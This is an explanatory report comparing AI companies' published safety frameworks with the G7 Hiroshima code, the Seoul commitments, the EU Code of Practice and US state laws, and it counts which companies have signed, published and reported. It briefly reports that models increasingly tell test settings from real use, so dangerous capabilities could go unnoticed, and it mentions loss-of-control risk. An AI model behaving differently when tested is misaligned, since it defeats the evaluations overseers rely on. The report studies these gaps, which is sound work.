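# Measuring the gap between AI companies' safety frameworks and international expectations

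## What company safety frameworks are and how a gap can be measured

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, released grades for the safety practices of eight AI companies. Cumming (2025) wrote in the institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that these practices "continue to fall far short of emerging global standards". A day later Kachwala (2025) reported the claim for Reuters in *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, along with OpenAI's reply that it tests its models "rigorously". The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which contains the grades, uses the milder phrase "fall short" and cites the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as one example of these standards.

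Whether the claim is right depends on which standard the graders applied and what they knew about the companies. Much of what outsiders know comes from safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the risks that companies most often cover: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation, while Cohere concentrates on risks such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

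### Where the frameworks came from

In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that a developer state in advance what level of AI capability its current protections can handle, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying models or making them more capable. Much of the appeal was that development would stop only if tests found dangerous capabilities, so people who expected catastrophe and people who thought the worry premature could accept the same rule.

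METR wanted such a policy to have five components:

- limits, meaning the observations that would make it unsafe to continue;
- the protections that current models need;
- evaluation procedures that catch early warning signs;
- a response, including readiness to pause;
- accountability, so that outsiders can verify that the company keeps its commitments and does not change them in a rushed or opaque way.

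METR also did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough to contain the risks. In METR's view, a company might in some scenarios continue its work if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, provided that it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, and OpenAI followed with a trial version that December. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks, and four more made the same promise later. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), Naver and Magic published theirs in the summer of 2024, and Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA followed between 3 and 17 February 2025, the month of the next summit,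 in Paris.

Those twelve companies are still the only ones with a framework in Zhu's collection, which runs to July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records no published framework for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai, and recommends that Mistral publish one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists Mistral and Z.ai, under its earlier name Zhipu AI, among the companies that made the Seoul promise but had not yet published a framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists three Z.ai staff as contributors to its framework for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but their contribution does not commit the company to anything.

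Frameworks change, so a measurement applies only to the version the researcher read. Seven of the twelve companies have issued at least two versions, and Anthropic has issued the most, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026. Frameworks began as voluntary policies, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most risk management in the industry as still voluntary. However, California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and signatories of the EU Code must maintain one. Some companies also have a second document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the California and EU rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Anyone comparing companies has to decide which of these documents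 to count.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks rest on if-then rules. Suppose a company writes a framework for one risk domain, biological weapons. It sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The model reaches this threshold if it could enable someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a known pathogen that they could not have made with ordinary internet access. Before each release, the company tests the model by giving planning tasks to two groups of novices, one with the model and one without. It counts the threshold as reached if the group with the model succeeds at twice the rate of the other group.

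In that case the company must have a safeguard, such as filters that stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get such help. A chief risk officer decides whether the filters meet that standard. If they do not, the company's pause commitment bars it from releasing the model or training a more capable one until they do.

Numbers like "99 of every 100" ideally follow from a risk tolerance, the largest risk that the company says it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Suppose the invented company accepts a chance of one in 100,000 per year that its model contributes to an attack with more than a thousand deaths. Suppose also that 200 people a year each make one serious attempt to misuse the model, and that one in 10,000 of those who get past the filters carries out such an attack. Filters that stop 99 of every 100 attempts would let two people through each year, for an annual risk of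 about one in 5,000, which is twenty times the tolerance. To meet the tolerance, the filters would have to fail no more than once in 2,000 attempts.

Every input in that calculation is open to dispute, but readers can at least see the inputs. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders have difficulty scrutinising this implicit tolerance. When a company states its tolerance, outsiders can also see if the company later loosens it.

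Real thresholds are less precise than the invented one. In the passages that METR collected, OpenAI's "High" level for biology is a model that can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, and the threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Neither phrase comes with a number, so two careful testers could disagree about whether the same results meet the threshold.

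Companies nonetheless act on such thresholds. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its framework requires safeguards at that level during development as well as before release. OpenAI made this decision itself, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations.

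METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Only three of the nine appear in all twelve frameworks.

| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 |
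| Deployment safeguards | Measures that prevent misuse of dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it would hold a model back from use | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it would stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Efforts to draw out all that a model can do, so that tests do not understate it | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
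| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of how it carries out the framework | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

A count like this shows whether a provision exists but little about how strong it is. In the two rows on halting, for example, Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development, and the pledges behind the other entries have since changed. The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

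Frameworks are standing policies, unlike system cards (also called model cards), which a company publishes with a particular model to report its test results and safeguards. Zhu leaves system cards out of a study of frameworks because they record what a company did at one point in time.

In an independent audit, an outside body with access to internal evidence checks a company's compliance with its own framework. Much outside scrutiny does not meet this definition. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that they use internally. This was not an audit because it assessed risks rather than whether each company had followed its framework.

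### Text, conduct and adequacy

Talk of companies "falling short" tends to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

A gap in text is a shortfall between what a standard requires and what a company has written down. To measure it, a researcher compares the company's documents with a reference standard, which is a text or checklist. The EU Code, for example, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers. A framework that spoke only of "significant" help to novices would arguably have a gap in text on that point, even if the company's tests were rigorous. The result also depends on the standard. A framework that looks nearly complete when compared with a short list of principles can look much less complete when compared with the nuclear industry's risk management rules.

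A gap in conduct arises when a company does not do what its framework says. The invented company might skip its novice trial to meet a launch date, or its chief executive might overrule the risk officer, while the framework's text stayed the same. Stelling and colleagues caution that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". A company may also do more than it has promised. Most of the evidence of what a company does, such as test logs and internal decisions, stays inside the company. Companies disclose some of it in system cards, which they write themselves.

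Gaps in text and in conduct also interact, because a company can look more compliant by promising less. If the invented company deletes the novice trial from its framework, it can stop running the trial without creating a gap in conduct. Zhu makes the related point that an auditor who works only from the current text takes every unannounced change as the new baseline.

The question of adequacy is whether following the framework would make the model safe. A company could do well on the other two questions and still fail this one. The novices in the trial might have had too little time to learn what the model could teach them. The filters might stop the hired testers but miss a more patient attacker. METR acknowledged in 2023 that the science of these evaluations was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch early warnings without constant false alarms. Bengio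 and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could still escape notice before release.

A company could address the adequacy question with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that sets out the risk a system poses. Other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes them as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. For now, adequacy is therefore harder to measure than text or conduct, and a perfect score on either of those does not show that a framework is adequate.

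The December 2025 claim mixes at least two of these questions. Cumming attributed the shortfall mainly to uneven "depth, specificity, and quality of implementation". Specificity is mostly about how the documents are written, while implementation is about what companies do.

### The kinds of evidence

Eight kinds of evidence bear on the gap, and they differ in which of the three questions they can help to answer.

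- Counts of which companies have signed, published or reported establish whether a text exists, which is only the start of the question about text.
- Side-by-side comparisons of company documents with the EU Code measure the gap in text against an international standard.
- Scores against a checklist, such as the 65 criteria of Stelling and colleagues, also measure a gap in text, though theirs is a gap from practices adapted from other high-risk industries.
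- Grades from expert panels touch on text, conduct and adequacy together, and a reader cannot easily separate the three in the final grade.
- Line-by-line comparisons of successive versions, such as Zhu's, reveal how the text has changed and whether a company has moved its own baseline.
- Repeated ratings over time can indicate whether a gap in text or conduct has narrowed, depending on what the rating covers and on whether the raters kept their method stable.
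- Checks of company behaviour against written commitments address conduct directly, as far as public evidence allows.
- Examinations by regulators and outside auditors can address conduct with internal evidence, and can reach adequacy if the examiners also test whether the safeguards work.

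## What governments and international bodies expect of developers

Three international texts set out what governments expect of the companies that build the most capable AI models: the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct (2023), the Seoul commitments (2024) and the EU Code (2025). The G7 code gives eight pages of general advice, while the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code has forty pages of specific commitments. A company can therefore satisfy one text and fall well short of another.

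### The Hiroshima Process code of conduct

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part, welcomed the code on 30 October 2023. The code is part of a wider package on AI, which Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* as the first of its kind from the group's leaders.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to any organisation that develops advanced AI, including universities and public bodies. Each jurisdiction may implement it differently. The G7 asked developers to follow the code while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

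Of the code's eleven actions, the first six are the most relevant to safety frameworks. Under these, developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, using both internal and "independent external testing measures". They should also keep looking for vulnerabilities and misuse after release, publish reports on significant new systems, share information about incidents, disclose their risk management policies, and protect model weights from theft. The other five actions cover watermarking, research priorities, uses of AI for problems such as climate change, technical standards, and data protection.

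The code lists some of the same risks as company frameworks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also lists bias, disinformation and threats to privacy, which most frameworks do not cover.

The code contains no thresholds. Its nearest equivalent to a pause commitment is a statement that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it does not define a substantial risk. An outsider can check whether a company has disclosed a risk management policy, but the code provides no basis for judging whether the policy is strict enough. The G7 promised to work on monitoring tools, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, now runs a voluntary reporting scheme based on the code.

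### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are voluntary promises by companies, which the UK and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. They carry no penalties. The sixteen original signatories came from the United States, Canada and France, as well as three countries outside the G7 (South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China).

The Seoul commitments are more demanding than the G7's code on the points that matter most for frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), included in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, requires each company to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company should explain how it chose them, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take input from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. It can define a threshold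 by a model's capabilities, estimated risk or other measures, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

The companies also promised to have processes for continuing development and deployment only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below that level.

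Other provisions are weaker. Risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks, so a company could comply by saying that none do. The only provision relevant to incidents is a general promise to work toward sharing information. Companies may change their approach, but they must say so publicly and give reasons, so the unannounced changes that Zhu looks for would be hard to reconcile with the commitments.

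Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different levels of risk. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at the Seoul summit to develop shared risk thresholds. Neither the commitments nor the later EU Code contains a shared numerical threshold.

### The EU Code's Safety and Security chapter

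The European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (the EU Code) on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, civil society and others, and the Commission confirmed on 1 August that it was an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are relevant to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

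The chapter contains ten commitments, which bind only the companies that sign. Since some scorecards paraphrase them, the exact wording is worth setting out.

**Commitment 1: the framework.** Signatories must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The standard therefore rises as the field improves, and a framework that met it in 2025 could fall short in 2027 without a word having changed. Among other things, the framework must contain:

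- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including risk tiers;
- the safeguards that each tier would require;
- estimates of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far;
- any process by which governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed;
- the allocation of responsibility for managing risk;
- the process for updating the framework.

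At least once a year after release, the company must itself assess adequacy (whether the framework is good enough for its models) and conduct (whether it has followed the framework), and list any lapses. The company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it. Every update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why.

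Under **Commitment 2 (identifying risks)**, every signatory must consider four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks, starting from a list of examples ranging from major accidents to the concentration of power. Manipulation is not among the risks that company frameworks most often cover, so their text is likely to have a gap there.

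**Commitment 3** covers risk analysis. For each risk, the company gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, estimates its probability and severity, and monitors the model after release. The Code accepts labels such as "moderate" or "critical" in place of numerical estimates, so a scorecard that marks a company down for lacking a numerical risk tolerance applies a stricter standard than the Code does.

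Signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, such as one that has already been through the full process. The second covers a company that searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. That company must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

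Evaluators count as independent only if they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or in management. After release, the company must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the first exception. The company normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

The evaluators test the model, but the chapter doesn't require an independent audit of whether the company has followed its framework. Commitment 8 requires external assurance about the company's processes only "as appropriate".

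**Commitment 4: deciding whether risks are acceptable.** For each of the four specified risks, the company must set risk tiers that are "defined in terms of model capabilities" and "measurable". At least one tier must be one "that has not been reached by the model", so the company has to add a higher tier when a model reaches the top one. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In every case, it must justify how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

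The Code does not define "measurable", which leaves room for dispute over thresholds without numbers, such as OpenAI's for biology.

The company must then apply a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and takes into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, novices in a trial might succeed 1.8 times as often with the model as without it, just under a threshold of two. If the company knows that its trials can understate this ratio by 20 percent, the true ratio could be as high as 2.25, so the company should treat the model as having reached the threshold. The Code does not set a size for the margin, so companies can adopt very different ones and each claim to comply.

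Signatories "will only proceed with the development, the making available on the market" or the use of a model if they have found its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The rule has no exception for a company whose competitors proceed. However, each company writes its own acceptance criteria. It could try to account for competitors' behaviour in those criteria, but it would have to justify to the AI Office how the resulting risk was still acceptable.

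Commitments 5 and 6 of the Code cover safety and security measures. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example when users try to trick the model or retrain it. The Code lists options, such as filtering outputs or releasing a model in stages, but does not require any of them.

Its security requirements are more concrete. Companies must set a security goal that includes protection against insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such an outside group as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. An appendix lists measures such as encryption and background checks, and a company that departs from one must achieve the same objective in another way. These requirements do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

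Under Commitment 7, a company must normally send the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model. The report must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It resembles a system card combined with a short safety case, but contains more evidence than companies usually publish, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

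**Commitment 8, on responsibility,** requires the company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The Code presumes that a company complies if it meets a list of conditions, including that a board committee or independent body oversees the work and that the executive who monitors it is not also in charge of research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities, on the grounds that this part of the commitment most needs clarification. Although this is one of the Code's more specific provisions, it was still open to interpretation fifteen months after the Code was published.

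**Commitment 9: incident reporting.** The deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

| Incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

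The company must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. It must submit a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

Commitment 10, on documentation, requires companies to keep detailed records for the AI Office. They have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information. This limits what outsiders can conclude from public documents, since a company's full framework may contain a safety margin that its public summary does not mention.

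### How a voluntary code gains legal force

Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Article 55 states these duties briefly, and the Code explains in detail how a company can fulfil them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission to begin a year later.

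A company that signs the code can cite its adherence as evidence that it complies with the Act. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a briefing by the law firm AKD, describes the benefits as less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods would bring. But adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it fulfils them by other adequate means. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code informs the Commission's assessment of these alternatives. For example, a non-signatory that relies entirely on its own staff to test a model may have to explain why its internal tests are as reliable as independent ones would have been, even though it has not broken a promise to use outside evaluators.

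The Code still leaves companies a great deal of discretion. GovAI finds that evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies do not have to disclose, as decisions, their views on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing.

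That criticism seems too strong for companies that have signed the Code. They must justify their acceptance criteria, explain how they decided to proceed and keep records of key decisions in case the AI Office requests them. But the Code requires explanations much more often than it prescribes specific choices, so two signatories could both comply while using different tiers, margins and tests.

### Where the texts agree

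An expectation can reasonably be called an international norm if governments in several regions have endorsed it and developers in several countries have accepted that it applies to them. It should also be specific enough for an outsider to recognise a breach. Legal force helps but is not essential, since people can treat a rule as binding without a court to enforce it.

| | Hiroshima Process code | Seoul commitments | EU Code |
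|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | None | Companies set thresholds for intolerable risk | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached, with a safety margin |
| Pausing | General advice against systems that pose substantial risks | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | No development, release or use unless the company finds the risk acceptable |
| Outside testing | Recommended | Companies consider outside results "as appropriate" | Required, with two exceptions |
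| Incident reporting | Companies share information, with no deadlines | General promise to work toward sharing information | First report to authorities within 2 to 15 days |
| Governance | Companies disclose policies and set up internal mechanisms | Companies assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Four defined responsibilities, extending to board level |

All three texts expect developers to assess serious risks before release, protect model weights, publish information about their risk management and organise themselves to carry it out. These shared expectations are the best candidates for norms. They are general, but a company with no risk management policy would clearly fail to meet them.

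All three texts endorse outside testing, but only the EU Code requires it for particular models. A company that never uses outside testers falls short of all three, while one that skips them for a single release may fall short only of the EU Code.

The Seoul signatories accepted both thresholds and pausing, and the EU Code later included more detailed provisions on both, though the G7's code has neither in any usable form. This is considerable support for the expectation that a company should say in advance what risk it would not accept, and should not proceed if it cannot keep below that level. The recent changes to pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta could be breaches of this expectation, or signs that it is weakening before it has become established. The companies' justifications help show which, because a company that explains why its case is exceptional still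 accepts the rule, while one that argues nobody should pause alone is disputing it.

The demands that appear only in the EU Code include tiers that must stay ahead of the company's models, the safety margin, forecasts of when models will reach the next tier, fixed deadlines for incident reports, and the separation of risk monitoring from product development. These provisions are also the easiest to turn into a detailed checklist. A study that measures companies against the Code will therefore tend to find the largest gaps on the points with the least international agreement.

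### State laws and other texts

In the United States, state laws have made frameworks a legal requirement. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Unlike the EU Code, the law does not treat harmful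 manipulation as a separate category.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of third parties, cybersecurity and internal governance. The law sets no minimum standard for most of them. For instance, a company must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, which is weaker than the EU Code's requirement that independent evaluators test the model. The law is stricter about critical safety incidents, which developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

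SB 53 is stricter about conduct. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. A company can therefore break California law by not following its framework, even where the framework goes beyond what the law requires. This gives companies a reason to promise less, which the law partly counters by requiring them to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

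New York has followed California closely. Its RAISE Act will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments in March 2026 aligned the Act with SB 53 and gave the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules. Illinois went further in July with a law that requires yearly independent audits as well as frameworks, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires such audits.

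These laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Other international and national texts are less useful for measuring safety frameworks. At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, AI companies voluntarily committed to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. These commitments include no thresholds for severe risk. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but it is guidance rather than law. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation,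 allows a company to seek certification from an outside auditor. It covers management processes and does not specify which model capabilities are too dangerous.

International standards could become more important under both the EU Code and California's SB 53. Signatories of the Code may be able to rely on such standards where they cover its provisions, and SB 53 requires companies to describe how they incorporate international standards. A detailed international standard on severe risks could therefore shape frameworks in both Europe and the United States.

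### Whether a European text can be an international norm

One objection to using the EU Code as a measure of international expectations is that the EU wrote it for its own market. Its stated aims include improving how that market functions, and its force comes from a European law. Governments elsewhere did not agree to its details, and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, opposes international regulation of AI. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU's technology commissioner nonetheless promised to keep seeking an international agreement. The EU has also backed a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety, which Finland and Norway made and 20 other countries have signed. This support suggests broad interest in common oversight, but not agreement on the Code.

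The reply is that the Code builds on earlier commitments by others. Its lists of risks resemble the G7's, and its rules on thresholds and pausing develop what companies promised in Seoul. Samwald and colleagues drew up the four specified risks "taking into account international approaches". The G7 also expected jurisdictions to turn its general code into more detailed rules, but left them free to do so in different ways. This last part of the reply therefore supports the Code as one legitimate interpretation of shared principles, not the only one.

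There is also evidence that the Code influences practice outside Europe. Soon after the chapter was published, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that it might indicate the norms that will shape global expectations. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers anywhere, draws primarily on the chapter. As enforcement approached, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI was aligning its practices with the Code. This is weaker evidence of a norm, because a company that sells in Europe has a legal reason to follow the Code whether or not it thinks others should.

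The reply therefore works well for the parts of the Code that restate what governments and companies had accepted elsewhere, but much less well for the Code's own additions. A study can fairly criticize a company with no thresholds for falling short of an international expectation, and of its own promise if it signed in Seoul. A company that has thresholds but no safety margin falls short of an EU requirement. That criticism is fair if the company signed the Code, but if it did not, the study would need to argue separately that a safety margin is good practice.

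## Counts of who has signed, published and reported

The simplest measure of the gap is whether a company has taken part at all. For the three international texts, this means making the Seoul commitments and publishing the framework promised there, signing the EU Code, and reporting under the Hiroshima Process. Only six companies have done all of this: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

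The table below combines METR's list of published frameworks, the signatories listed on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* web page in September 2026, and the reports on the OECD's list at the end of November 2026.

| Company | Made the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Signed the EU Code | Reported to the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
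| xAI | Yes | Yes | Safety and Security chapter only | No |
| G42, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes | No, but pledged to |
| IBM | Yes | Summary of existing practices only | Yes | No |
| Samsung | Yes | For on-device AI only | No | No |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

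### The Seoul commitments

Companies that made the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a framework. Seven of the twelve published frameworks appeared that month, so the deadline probably had some effect.

Eight of the twenty signatories missed the deadline altogether. In late 2025 METR listed six that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR leaves both out of its total of twelve, but a more lenient count would include them and reach fourteen.

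The total was still twelve in July 2026, when Zhu's collection ended, and it does not appear to have changed since. METR's survey also listed twelve in November 2026, but METR had last revised it in December 2025, so it is weak evidence about the months after July.

None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Z.ai) has published a framework. When the UK government announced the commitments, it emphasised that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had joined, and named Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute. Neither has published a framework as promised, although G42, another Emirati company, has.

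The count has also become harder to interpret. In early 2025, publishing a framework was good evidence that a company was keeping a voluntary promise. California now requires large developers to publish one, so a framework from OpenAI or Meta may only show that the company is obeying the law. The total could therefore stay at twelve even if voluntary commitment declined.

The count also does not distinguish strong frameworks from weak ones. Anthropic and Cohere each add one to the total, although Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework 34 percent on their checklist and Cohere's 8 percent. The Future of Life Institute tries to go further by recording whether companies have put their frameworks into practice. It describes those of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Its description of Anthropic's framework,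 at least, is based on the company's own answer to a survey.

### The EU Code

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU Code, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies may therefore have signed more because they thought it was the easiest way to comply with the AI Act than because they agreed with the Code.

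Meta was the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. His objection was to what the Code adds to the Act, and Meta is still bound by the Act's basic duties. In April 2026 Meta also published a second version of its own safety framework, now called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers loss of control as well as cyber, chemical and biological risks. Ranking companies only by whether they signed the Code would put Meta below Mistral, which signed but has no published framework.

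xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the AI Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. For severe risks, however, xAI has accepted the same commitments as the companies that signed the whole Code, so a study of safety frameworks should count it as a signatory.

The European Commission's list of signatories shrank from 28 names plus xAI in April 2026 to 21 plus xAI by September. Eight names disappeared, including Lawise, Accexible and Humane Technology, and one new company, AI Studio Delta, joined. No leading developer left. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to what the Commission calls a "small number" of providers, so most of the signatures, including those that disappeared, probably have no bearing on how companies manage severe risks.

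A separate EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories. That code is unrelated to safety frameworks, although the figure sometimes appears in discussions of AI companies' support for "the EU code".

### Reports under the Hiroshima Process

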